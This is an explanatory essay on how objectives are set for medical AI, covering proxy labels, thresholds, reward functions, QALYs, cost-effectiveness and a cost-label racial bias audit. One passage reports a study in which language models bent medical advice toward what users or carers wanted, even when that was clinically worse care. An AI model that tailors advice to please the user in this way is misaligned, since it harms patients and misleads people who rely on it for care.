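# Patient welfare as the objective of healthcare AI

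## Where a medical system's objective comes from

Hospitals, insurers and patients now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as reading scans, estimating who is about to fall seriously ill, suggesting drug doses and answering questions about symptoms. Every such system has an objective, which is whatever its makers and owners built, trained or configured it to achieve. Sometimes the objective is a formula in the code, but often it follows from the design without anyone having written it down. Patient welfare is how well a patient's life goes, as far as care affects it. Theories of welfare differ, but under almost any of them a system can achieve its objective and leave the patient no better off.

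In an invented case, a hospital installs software that predicts which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of going home. Ruth is 76, lives alone and has heart failure. The software puts her risk at 40 per cent, near the top of the ward's list, so a nurse phones her twice in the first week. On the twelfth day Ruth comes back by ambulance. She had stopped taking her water tablets because they got her up four times a night and she had fallen once on the way to the bathroom. Nobody had asked her about the tablets. The hospital's analysts will count the warning as a correct prediction, but Ruth was no better off. With more phone calls she might have stayed at home, breathless and frightened, until day thirty-one, and the hospital's readmission figures would have looked better.

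Real systems show the same gap. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on whether AI will make medicine more humane, argues that greater accuracy does not automatically improve health. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) looked at predictive systems in courts, schools and hospitals and found mixed results. Developers test most of these systems for accuracy, but nobody is accountable for whether people end up better off. In one of the paper's examples, deaths fell after a hospital introduced a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. In another, outside researchers found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while setting off alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. That is also a failure of accuracy,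 so it illustrates the gap less clearly. US regulation does not necessarily catch either kind of failure. According to an expert report quoted by Stanford Medicine (2025), clearance by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, does not necessarily require evidence of better clinical outcomes.

### Five places where a goal enters

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) argues that human values enter a medical model at every stage of its development and use. Five of these entry points matter most for patient welfare: the training target, the decision threshold, the reward function, the training and instructions of a language model, and the purpose of the institution that deploys the system.

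The makers of a predictive model pick one outcome from past records, the **training target** or label, and adjust the model until its estimates match that outcome as closely as possible. In Ruth's hospital, the label was a return within thirty days. Medical records have no entry for whether a patient was better off, so the label is nearly always a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Some proxies differ greatly from what they stand for. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes an algorithm for selecting patients for extra care that used past medical spending as a proxy for need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who used fewer services.

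Even with a sound label, the choice to aim for accuracy is a value judgement. Accuracy is a reasonable goal, but it can leave out things that matter to patients. Yu and colleagues give the example of an equation that doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, because measuring the filtering rate directly is laborious. To bring the estimates closer to the measured rate, its designers adjusted the result according to whether the patient was Black. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance and equity.

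Someone has to decide how high a risk estimate must be before the software raises an alarm or recommends treatment. That level is the **decision threshold**. Suppose Ruth's hospital phones everyone whose risk is above 30 per cent. If it raises the threshold to 50 per cent, Ruth no longer gets a call, although neither she nor the model has changed. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss someone who needed help, compared with troubling someone who did not, and patients may weigh those two mistakes differently. In practice, the threshold may depend on how many nurses are free to make calls. Doctors also apply thresholds to the kidney equation to decide who qualifies for a transplant, who may donate a kidney and who needs a lower dose of a drug.

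Researchers use **reinforcement learning** for treatments that need repeated adjustment. The program learns which action to take in each situation to collect the highest total score, and the **reward function** is the rule that assigns the points. For example, a system that sets drug doses in intensive care might gain one point for every patient who leaves alive and lose one for every death. Pain, confusion and the ability to walk afterwards don't affect the score, so nothing in the training discourages the system from causing pain or confusion, or from leaving patients unable to walk. A bad reward function is in one respect worse than a bad label, because it produces a whole course of treatment designed well for the wrong goal, rather than a misleading estimate that a doctor can still discount. Yu and colleagues describe writing reward functions as an open research problem, because clinical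 situations are so numerous and patients value the results differently.

A **large language model** learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of writing, so the developers' choice of text already affects its priorities. In fine-tuning, hired people write sample answers, and others rank the answers that the model produces. The developers use these rankings to build a reward model, which guides further training so that the system learns to maximise what the raters liked. OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and raters preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

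Whoever writes a model's instructions can shift its advice towards their own interests without retraining it. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who has always been short, at the tenth percentile for his age, with no known medical cause. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections and a rare risk of side effects, for little or no extra height. His doctor may think the treatment is not worthwhile, while the boy may think even two centimetres would justify it. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same case each time and told it to take the perspective of the treating physician, then the insurance company, then the parents. GPT-4 is several generations old now, but companies still set up their models with instructions of this kind.

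The institution's purpose lies outside the software. Ruth's hospital could use her 40 per cent prediction to send a nurse to her home or to steer her towards a facility whose readmissions count against somebody else. Liu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to trace how an organisation uses its resources to pursue its goals, and to ask what it would have done without the model. Predictive tools are often used to ration a scarce resource, and adding more of that resource may do more good than better ranking who gets it. If two nurses are looking after sixty high-risk patients, a third nurse could well help more than a better model. Liu and colleagues also warn that such systems can make cost-cutting seem legitimate.

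### Acting on someone else's behalf

In all five places, someone other than the patient usually makes the choice. Economists have long studied this situation as the **principal-agent problem**, in which one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose interests may differ. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified AI objective as the same problem.

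Long before medicine used software, patients could not check whether a doctor had done his best for them. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of this problem in 1963. A patient cannot try out an operation before having it, severe illness is too rare in one life for her to learn much from experience, and she knows far less than the doctor about what a treatment will do. Arrow's solution is insurance against the failure of treatment. She would in effect pay only for results, so the doctor's superior knowledge would no longer worry her. Without such insurance, she delegates much of the decision to the doctor and relies on a weaker protection, his social obligation to use his knowledge for her benefit. People expect his advice on further treatment to be free of self-interest, and they expect him to put accuracy above pleasing his customers when he certifies an illness.

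Arrow did not think doctors met this obligation perfectly, and health economists have since studied many ways they fall short. According to *Practical implementation of generative artificial intelligence systems in healthcare*, the most commonly cited is provider-induced demand, in which providers choose treatments that suit their own interests rather than the patient's. Doctors may also be serving both the patient and the insurer. *Exploring physician agency under demand‐side cost sharing* describes them as imperfect agents of both, each of whom knows less than the doctor does.

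AI adds another delegation. *Practical implementation* treats the clinician as the principal and the AI system as the agent, so the patient is two steps away from the advice, and the system's objective was chosen by a developer who has met neither the patient nor the clinician. The problem remains when someone consults the system directly, because that person may not be the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on cases in which parents, pet owners and carers decide for someone else. It held the medical facts fixed and varied the user's stated preference, which sometimes favoured clinically worse care. In matched cases of elderly patients, a preference for worse care had a similar effect on the advice whether the patient or a carer expressed it. That suggests the models respond strongly to what the user wants and much less to whether the user is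 the patient.

Arrow's remedy also depends on an agent who can accept an obligation, which physicians traditionally do through a public promise. In the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948), a modern successor to the Hippocratic Oath, they pledge that "the health and well-being of my patient will be my first consideration". The 2017 revision added "well-being", along with a promise to respect the patient's autonomy and dignity, as the American Medical Association's *Global physician ethics pledge gets biggest makeover in decades* explains. The pledge does not define well-being, and a first consideration leaves room for others. A doctor can manage with this vagueness because she can ask the patient what matters to him, but a developer turning the pledge into an objective would have to decide in advance what well-being means and what else counts, without being able to ask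 the patients.

The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) applies the idea to software. It puts human needs and well-being above performance metrics. Under the statement, physicians should ensure that AI tools are used only where they benefit patients, and a licensed physician must review a system's output, and keep final authority over it, before it shapes care. The principles also address developers and payers, but the specific recommendations for developers concern transparency and designing tools with doctors. The duty of loyalty to the individual patient remains with the physician. That seems a lot to rest on one person's review, and it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot at home.

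### Four principles and no ranking

Medical ethics has a fuller framework than the pledge. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which came out in 1979, defend four principles:

- respect for autonomy, which means letting patients make their own decisions;
- beneficence, or doing good;
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm;
- justice, which includes the fair distribution of care.

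None of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles outranks the others. Each is binding *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in a particular case. Forty years after publishing the principles, Beauchamp and Childress were still correcting readers who thought autonomy was the dominant one. They give two examples of autonomy being overridden, namely quarantine, which restricts liberty to protect public health, and doctors breaching confidentiality to warn someone in danger. When principles conflict, they recommend specification, which means spelling out what a principle requires in that kind of case, and balancing, which means judging which consideration weighs more.

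Ruth's tablets are a small example of such a conflict. Beneficence favours persuading her to take them. If she understands the risk and would still rather sleep through the night, autonomy favours letting her. Any time a nurse spends on her is also unavailable to other patients. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a harsher hypothetical conflict, in which an AI agent manages the care of a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer. In one version, the agent gives a third line of treatment, as requested, and the toxic effects lead to the patient's death.

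A clinician can weigh competing goals when they conflict, but software that ranks treatments needs some weighting beforehand, even if its designers never think of it as one. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life and left out its quality. The paper calls this "machine paternalism" because the programmers' values displace the patient's. It also offers the reply that a doctor who understands what the system maximises can tell the patient and allow for it. That works well enough when the goal is a single known quantity such as length of life, but it is harder to see how a doctor would do it with a language model whose priorities came from thousands of rankings by hired raters.

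A deeper objection concerns the principles themselves. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that nobody can specify or balance them without already having a view of what is good and bad for people, and that the framework doesn't provide one. Beauchamp and Childress answer the related complaint of vagueness by pointing to specification and balancing, but the objection is that those steps themselves need more support. If the objection is right, a designer can learn from the four principles what to take into account, but not how much weight to give each consideration.

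### Three separate questions

The question of whether patient welfare can be the objective of a medical system combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Can anyone specify patient welfare? A label, a threshold or a reward function needs something definite, but theories of welfare conflict, and so do patients' own views. Someone who thinks that no formula could capture a good life for Ruth would answer no, but might still accept that some proxies are much better than others.

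Even with a good specification, developers may not be able to make a system pursue it. Training relies on records and ratings, and a system can score well on those while doing little for the patient. The system's advice also helps only if clinicians act on it sensibly.

A medical system that serves patients may stop doing so once other people own and use it. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the private sector funds a growing share of AI research, with possible trade-offs between benefits to patients and benefits to industry. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* raises the prospect of AI that serves insurers and administrators instead of patients. Good engineering offers little protection against this. A hospital could buy a model built carefully around patients' own accounts of how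 they are doing, then raise the threshold at which the model flags patients because a nurse has resigned.

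## What patient welfare means and how it is measured

A developer who wants to use patient welfare as a label or a reward function must first define it. The principle of beneficence doesn't settle the definition, because according to *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying*, Beauchamp and Childress don't directly say what benefiting a person involves. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and health economists have a method for turning a mixture of them into a number.

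### Three theories and one patient

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, from that person's point of view. Health may be part of it but is not plausibly all of it. Many introductions, including the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), sort the theories into three families. The division goes back to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues for a more detailed map, quotes his definitions, and they come to roughly this:

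- on hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make his life happiest, which hedonists usually take to mean the greatest balance of pleasure over pain;
- on desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil his desires over his whole life;
- on objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and friendship, knowledge and health are typical entries.

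Ruth, the patient with heart failure, is back in hospital and has several options for when she leaves. She could move to a nursing home, where staff would help her at night and give her a little morphine for her breathlessness. She would be drowsy but comfortable, and she was happier than she expected when she stayed there for a fortnight last winter. She could go home without her water tablets, which is what she wants, but she would be breathless and often frightened. Or she could take the full dose of the tablets and spend twelve weeks in a supervised exercise class. She would dislike the class and has already refused it once, but by the end she could probably walk to the shops and visit friends again.

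A hedonist would choose the nursing home, assuming Ruth stayed as content there as she was last winter. A desire theorist would send her home. The exercise class would be the best choice on most objective lists, because getting about and seeing friends are good for her even if she doesn't want them.

All three theories have well-known problems. The standard objection to hedonism is the experience machine, an imagined device that would give you whatever experiences you like for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to be plugged in, which suggests that they care about what really happens to them as well as how it feels. The medical equivalent is a doctor who tells a dying man that his scan is clear so that he will enjoy his last months more. Desire theories have trouble with wishes based on a mistake. Ruth might not want to go home if she knew what the nights would be like, so many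 desire theorists count only the wishes she would have if she were well informed, and somebody then has to guess what those are. Objective-list theories have the problem of who writes the list. A developer who builds one into software risks the same paternalism as the designers of Watson for Oncology.

In some cases the disagreement is about whether to keep a patient alive. People in a minimally conscious state show only slight or intermittent signs of awareness. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’* explains that, on a pure desire account, their well-being may depend on the wishes they expressed beforehand, so doctors should respect an earlier refusal of treatment. A hedonist would consider what the patient feels now, which might be mild contentment. *Towards a Less Ideal Theory About Well-being*, which discusses lasting illness after COVID-19, points out that the choice of theory also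 affects how severe a disease seems and how well people expect a treatment to work. Health systems often use both judgements to allocate resources, and in some countries the theory may influence who has a right to sick leave.

Some writers think medicine needs its own theory of welfare. *Making good choices* (2016) argues that the traditional philosophical theories fit medicine poorly, and that bioethicists have paid too little attention to what they need a theory of welfare to do. *Beneficence, Interests, and Wellbeing in Medicine* proposes an account that combines how well the patient functions with her own view of her good. That sounds right for Ruth, and it explains why her case is hard, because the exercise class is the best option for her functioning but her own house is the best by her own view. Software that ranked her options would need a weight for each component.

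### Benefit to whom, and by whose judgement

"Patient benefit" is the stated aim of most medical research and policy, but the phrase is ambiguous because benefit can be objective or subjective. A drug may lower a man's blood pressure by 15 points, which his doctor can measure, while he feels no different, or slightly worse because it makes him dizzy.

Benefit can also be measured for an individual or for a population. Suppose a drug cuts the share of people who have a heart attack within five years from 5 in 100 to 4 in 100. If 100,000 people take it, 1,000 of them avoid a heart attack, which is a large benefit to the population. But of every 100 people who take it, about 95 would not have had a heart attack anyway, four still have one, and one avoids one because of the drug. Nobody can tell which person that is. Whether the other 99 have benefited depends on whether a lower risk is a benefit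 in itself.

Clinicians, researchers and funders have different jobs, so it may be reasonable for them to use different ideas of benefit. A funder needs totals across a population, while a clinician needs to know what will help the person in front of her. Problems arise when people use a number for a purpose it doesn't suit. Predictive software makes this easy because its developers fit a model to thousands of past patients, and clinicians then see the result for an individual patient.

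### How health economists put a number on it

The usual measure is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). It needs a **quality weight** for each state of health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Economists get these weights by asking people to make choices in hypothetical situations.

In the **standard gamble**, an interviewer asks someone to choose between living the rest of their life in a particular health state, such as severe arthritis, and taking a treatment that gives full health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until the person finds the two options equally attractive. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble, and therefore the health state, is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Someone who would accept a 90 per cent chance of a cure, but nothing lower, gives severe arthritis a weight of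 0.9.

The **time trade-off** replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer might offer a choice between ten years with severe asthma and fewer years in full health. If a person values eight healthy years the same as ten with asthma, the weight is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

These methods can produce different weights for the same illness because the answers partly measure attitudes to risk and time. Someone who hates taking risks will demand a high p in the standard gamble, whatever the illness. In the time trade-off, a person who cares little about the distant future will readily give up years at the end of life, which makes the illness look worse.

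Interviewing every patient in this way would take too long, so many studies use a questionnaire. The best known is the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version offers five answers to each question, giving 3,125 possible health states. Researchers typically ask members of the public to value a sample of these states and estimate the rest statistically. When Ruth fills in the form, an analyst looks up the weight for her five answers in a table. That weight depends on both her description of her health and how the public values that state. A few states have weights below zero because the public judged them worse than death.

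The rest is arithmetic. If a patient spends t₁ years in a state with weight q₁, then t₂ years in a state with weight q₂, and so on, the total is

QALYs = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + …

Daniel, an invented patient, is 61 and has advanced cancer. His doctors can offer two treatments. Option A would probably give him three years, but with a lot of pain and fatigue. Option B would give him two years, but much better ones.

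| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 3 | 2 |
| Quality weight | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| QALYs | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Alive in 30 months | Yes | No |

Software that maximised years of life would recommend A, and software that maximised QALYs would recommend B. But Daniel's daughter is about to begin a long course of fertility treatment, and if it works, her baby will be born in about thirty months. Daniel wants to be there more than anything else, so he would choose A. He understands the numbers, but they don't take this wish into account.

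They leave it out because, in the formula, the value of a year depends only on Daniel's health during it. A year with a grandchild counts the same as one without. The order of the years makes no difference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even when the total well-being is equal. Economists could instead ask Daniel to value each whole course of illness, including the birth. That would reflect his views more accurately, but they would need a separate interview for every patient and every possible course, and could no longer rely on a standard table.

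The QALY doesn't clearly belong to any one theory of well-being. Its weights come from preferences, which fits desire theories, but these are usually the preferences of people other than the patient. The questionnaire's five aspects of health resemble a short objective list. Multiplying quality by time resembles the hedonism of Jeremy Bentham, who valued pleasures by their intensity and duration. This mixture probably helps explain why people with quite different views of welfare can use the QALY, and why none of them is entirely satisfied with it.

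### Objections to the QALY

The choice of raters can change which option scores higher. If the raters had given Daniel's condition under option A a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, A would have scored higher, by 1.65 QALYs to 1.6. A difference of 0.05 is small for a weight based on hypothetical choices by people who may never have had cancer.

The usual defence of asking the public is that the public pays for care, through taxes or premiums, and that anyone might fall ill. People who value illnesses before they know which ones they will get are in much the same position as people choosing an insurance policy. That is a decent argument for using public weights to divide a shared budget, but a much weaker one for using them to advise Daniel, who already knows which illness he has.

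Patients' own ratings are also hard to interpret. People who live with a chronic illness or a disability often rate their condition higher than healthy people who imagine having it. Patients may know more, because healthy people think about what they would lose and forget how much of life would carry on. Or patients may have lowered their expectations, in which case a good rating could hide a real loss. Philosophers disagree even about whether one theory of well-being applies to everyone. Most look for a single theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a view on which one theory might apply to able-bodied people and another to people with disabilities.

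Switching to patients' ratings doesn't remove the unfairness that disabled people object to. Suppose the public gives paraplegia a weight of 0.5 and people who have it give it 0.8. A drug that adds ten years of life yields 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 5 for someone with paraplegia if analysts use the public's weight, so saving the disabled person's life counts for half as much. Using the patients' weight raises the 5 QALYs to 8, which is still less than 10. But a treatment that restored the ability to walk would then gain 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.5, so people who wanted it would have a weaker claim on the budget because they had coped well.

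The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses treatments, has developed an alternative called the equal value of life years gained, or evLY. It gives every added year of life the same weight, 0.851, which is the average health of the US population. Ten extra years then count as 8.51 for both people. This answers the complaint about life-saving treatment, but it ignores whether one person's added years are painful or good. If Daniel would die almost at once without treatment, all his years are added years, so option A scores about 2.55 and option B about 1.70. Policy makers can look at both measures, but a system that has to rank treatments still needs a rule for when the measures give different rankings.

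The deepest objection is to adding gains across different people. A treatment that gives 1,000 people 0.01 QALYs each, less than four days of full health, has the same total as one that gives a dying person ten healthy years, but few people would hesitate to choose the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related puzzle for simple hedonism, in which you choose between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure for as long as you like. If only the total matters, you should choose the oyster once its life is long enough. Some people accept that conclusion, but many would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

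Adding up gains within one life is easier to defend, because the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit, though even that is disputed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. The encyclopedia entry replies that a visit to the dentist feels more like weighing one pain against another. When the gains and losses fall on different people, no one person has both to weigh. The thousand patients may be glad of their four days, but this does not make up for the loss to the one who died.

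Health systems have responded by adding other criteria. Many consider disease severity as well as cost-effectiveness, and some also explicitly consider whether the patient benefit is large. Sandman, Liliemark and colleagues (2024), in *Is a larger patient benefit always better in healthcare priority setting?*, point out that a cost-effectiveness assessment already includes the size of the benefit, so it is unclear how to balance benefit size against cost-effectiveness. Another remedy, which philosophers call prioritarianism, is to give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, though how much more is again a matter of judgement.

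The best defense of the QALY is that people who refuse to use quality weights still use them implicitly. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that medicine aims both to prolong life and to improve its quality, and that these aims can conflict. Ranking treatments by length of life alone, as Watson for Oncology did, amounts to giving every state short of death a weight of 1. That is a much stranger weight for severe pain than 0.5, and a doctor would have found it harder to challenge because nobody wrote it down.

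### Patients' own reports in AI systems

Asking patients is a more direct way to find out how they are doing. Patient-reported outcome measures are tested questionnaires that record a patient's account of pain, mobility or mood without a clinician's interpretation. Some, like the EQ-5D, are generic and can be used to compare different illnesses. Others cover a single disease and are usually better at detecting small changes in it.

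*Embedding patient-reported outcomes at the heart of artificial intelligence health-care technologies* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use patient-reported outcomes. They can be a model's input, the output it learns to predict, or the measure researchers use to judge whether the model helped.

One example of using patients' reports as an input is a model for people taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release the immune system to attack a tumour. Sometimes the immune system attacks healthy organs as well. The model accurately predicted these side effects from symptom reports and records of earlier reactions, but the data on side effects came from only 34 patients, and the study did not test the model on an outside group. Using patients' reports as an input also does not change a model's objective. An insurer, for example, could feed pain scores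 into a model that predicts costs.

Making the patient's report the model's output changes the objective. One pilot study trained a model to predict whether a knee replacement would give people a worthwhile improvement, defined by the **minimal clinically important difference**, the smallest change that patients perceive as beneficial. Such a tool can show a patient how many people like her improved significantly, stayed about the same or got worse, which is much closer to what she wants to know than the surgeon's success rate.

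Patients' reports can also correct doctors' measurements. Cruz Rivera and colleagues describe a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues. People in underserved groups report more knee pain than others, and radiologists' gradings of the damage did not explain the difference. The study trained a model on X-rays from a racially and socioeconomically diverse group to predict the patients' own pain scores. The model predicted pain in underserved groups much more accurately than the radiologists did, and it accounted for much of the gap. The X-rays therefore contained information about the extra pain that the radiologists had missed, and a model trained to copy their gradings would probably have missed it too.

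The third use is to test whether a system helps at all. In the MAPREHAB trial, sensors measure how people walk as they recover from hip or knee surgery, and one group also gets a personalised exercise plan based on the results. The researchers record quality of life as well as walking, since a patient's gait could improve without her feeling any better. A review found that only 152 of 627 trials of medical AI (24 per cent) included at least one measure reported by patients. That figure overstates how many measured welfare, because the reviewers also counted ratings of how easy a product was to use. Only 23 of the 152 tested clinical decision support.

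Cruz Rivera and colleagues identify six obstacles. The most important for the choice of objective is that developers often train and test systems against clinicians' judgments rather than what happened to patients. "Expert-level accuracy" usually means agreement with experts, and a system that reaches it will also miss what those experts overlook. Large sets of patient reports would help, but they exist for only a few conditions, are scattered, and may not represent the people who will use the system. Someone as ill as Ruth, for instance, may not feel up to filling in a questionnaire, so a model could easily learn from patients healthier than she is.

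The remaining obstacles are more practical. Hospitals may choose an unsuitable questionnaire or have no good way to collect the answers. Some clinicians doubt the value of the reports or have no time for them, although training seems to help. Studies of AI and of patient-reported outcomes are also often badly designed. In an earlier review of 15 studies that applied machine learning to these outcomes, nine did not adequately describe how the researchers built their models.

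Perhaps the most encouraging result in this area comes from a cancer trial, published in 2016, that used no AI. Patients reported their symptoms through a website, which automatically emailed their clinicians when something needed attention. These patients lived longer, had a better quality of life and spent less time in hospital, probably because someone acted sooner on what they reported. A more sophisticated system would probably not help much if clinicians didn't read the emails.

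### One patient and all the others

When patients share a healthcare budget, "patient welfare" can mean the welfare of one patient or of all of them, and the two meanings can require different recommendations.

Health economists compare treatments by the **incremental cost-effectiveness ratio**, which is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

(cost of new treatment − cost of old treatment) ÷ (QALYs from new treatment − QALYs from old treatment)

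Suppose option B costs $12,000 more than option A and gives Daniel 0.1 more QALYs, which works out to $120,000 per additional QALY. If his insurer pays for treatments only up to $100,000 per QALY, it will refuse to pay the difference. The result is very sensitive to the weights. If the weight for option A were 0.52 instead of 0.5, B would add only 0.04 QALYs and the ratio would rise to $300,000 per QALY.

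A limit on the cost per QALY makes sense because the money has other uses. If home visits for people with heart failure gain one QALY for every $20,000, then the $12,000 that would buy Daniel a tenth of a QALY could buy six-tenths for people like Ruth. Those people are patients as well, though Daniel's doctor will never meet them. A system that takes cost into account may therefore be serving patient welfare, provided that the savings really do go to other patients. (Donated organs raise the same conflict in a form that money cannot relieve.)

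In *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (October 2026), Robert Wachter, chair of the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a case in which the two aims conflict. He imagines a new treatment for Alzheimer's disease that slows the illness by several months and costs $250,000 a year. Software that recommends anything that might help the individual patient would always recommend it. Wachter thinks paying for it with public money would be foolish in a country with tens of millions of uninsured people and underfunded schools.

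He doesn't calculate a cost per QALY, but some assumed figures show the scale. Suppose a year of treatment lets a patient spend six months in a mild stage of the disease (weight 0.7) instead of a moderate stage (weight 0.4). The gain is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 QALYs, so $250,000 of treatment costs about $1.7 million per QALY. The same money spent on home visits, at $20,000 per QALY, would gain 12.5 QALYs. Even if the drug's true benefit were five times as large, it would still cost over $300,000 per QALY.

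Wachter calls the decision whether software should recommend only cost-effective care "a values choice, not a technical one", and he thinks either setting would cause trouble. Software that always does its best for the individual would put the health system on a path to bankruptcy, while software that defaulted to cost-effectiveness would soon prompt talk of "AI death panels". Recommending whatever helps the patient is not neutral, though a developer may think it is because a loyal doctor would traditionally do the same. It commits other people's money without regard to what they would lose. Recommending only what is cost-effective commits the patient to a sacrifice for strangers, at a threshold somebody else chose. More accurate predictions of the drug's effect would not settle which approach is better.

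Wachter's warning about bankruptcy may be too strong, because recommending a treatment is different from paying for it. Doctors could keep arguing for their patients while a public body or an insurer set the limits. This arrangement has merit because the patient keeps an advocate and whoever refuses the drug has to do so openly. But it depends on the payer refusing some treatments, and Wachter argues that doctors' decisions about tests, prescriptions and admissions drive most of the roughly $6 trillion the United States spends on health care each year. He expects the setting to matter more as these tools become part of the electronic health record and their recommendation becomes the default action. He adds that "right to try" laws might force systems to recommend anything that could help.

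Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* that his own solution is transparency, with the software giving clinicians several recommendations and explaining the trade-offs of each. That would suit Daniel's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because he would live with the result and could tell his doctor about the baby once he had seen the options. In the Alzheimer's case, the people who stand to lose do not take part in the decision. A doctor who can see that the drug costs $1.7 million per QALY still has to decide whether she is entitled to withhold it for their sake.

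## Choosing what to predict: cost, need or benefit

A doctor who knows what a drug costs per QALY can argue about whether to prescribe it. Developers make a similar decision when they choose the label a predictive model is trained to predict, but the doctors who use the model may never hear about it. Suppose a hospital can offer extra nursing to 3 per cent of its patients. It could choose those who will cost the most next year, those who will be the sickest, or those whom the nursing will help the most. These groups overlap but are not the same, and a model can be very good at identifying one when the hospital needs another.

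### A score trained on cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose candidates. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can seldom inspect them, but this team had the product's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later health records, so they could work out both the size of a disparity and its cause.

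The study covered 49,618 insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

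Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Earlier clinical studies suggest that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

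The cause was the label the manufacturer had trained the software to predict, which was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The software predicted spending equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who checked its accuracy by race would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

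But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and more dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients may also trust the health system less. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their assigned doctor was Black.

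### Why better prediction does not help

A simple model shows how this happens. Let N be a patient's need, measured as what full treatment of her illnesses would cost. Let A be the share of that treatment she actually gets, and let ε be random variation that averages out to zero. Her cost C is then

C = N × A + ε

The best possible prediction of C is N × A. A developer can reduce the error from ε with more data or a better algorithm, but the prediction will still depend on A.

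Two hypothetical patients, Alma and Beth, are competing for one place. Alma needs $12,000 of care but will get only 70 per cent of it, costing $8,400, because the clinic is two bus rides away and she can't leave work. Beth needs $9,000 of care and will get all of it. If the place goes to the patient with the higher predicted cost, a perfect cost model selects Beth, even though Alma needs more care. Improving a less accurate model would only make it select Beth more reliably.

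If A were the same for everyone, cost would rank patients in the right order. If A varied but had nothing to do with race or income, the ranking would contain errors, but they wouldn't systematically disadvantage any group. The harm arises because A is lower for people who were already getting less care, so the model scores their lack of treatment as good health.

The label in Ruth's hospital, a return within thirty days, has the same problem as cost because it also depends on access to care. A patient as ill as Ruth who lives two hours from the nearest emergency department may put off coming back. If he dies at home on day twenty, he has the same label in the training data as a patient who recovered.

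### Changing the label

The audit's best-known figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

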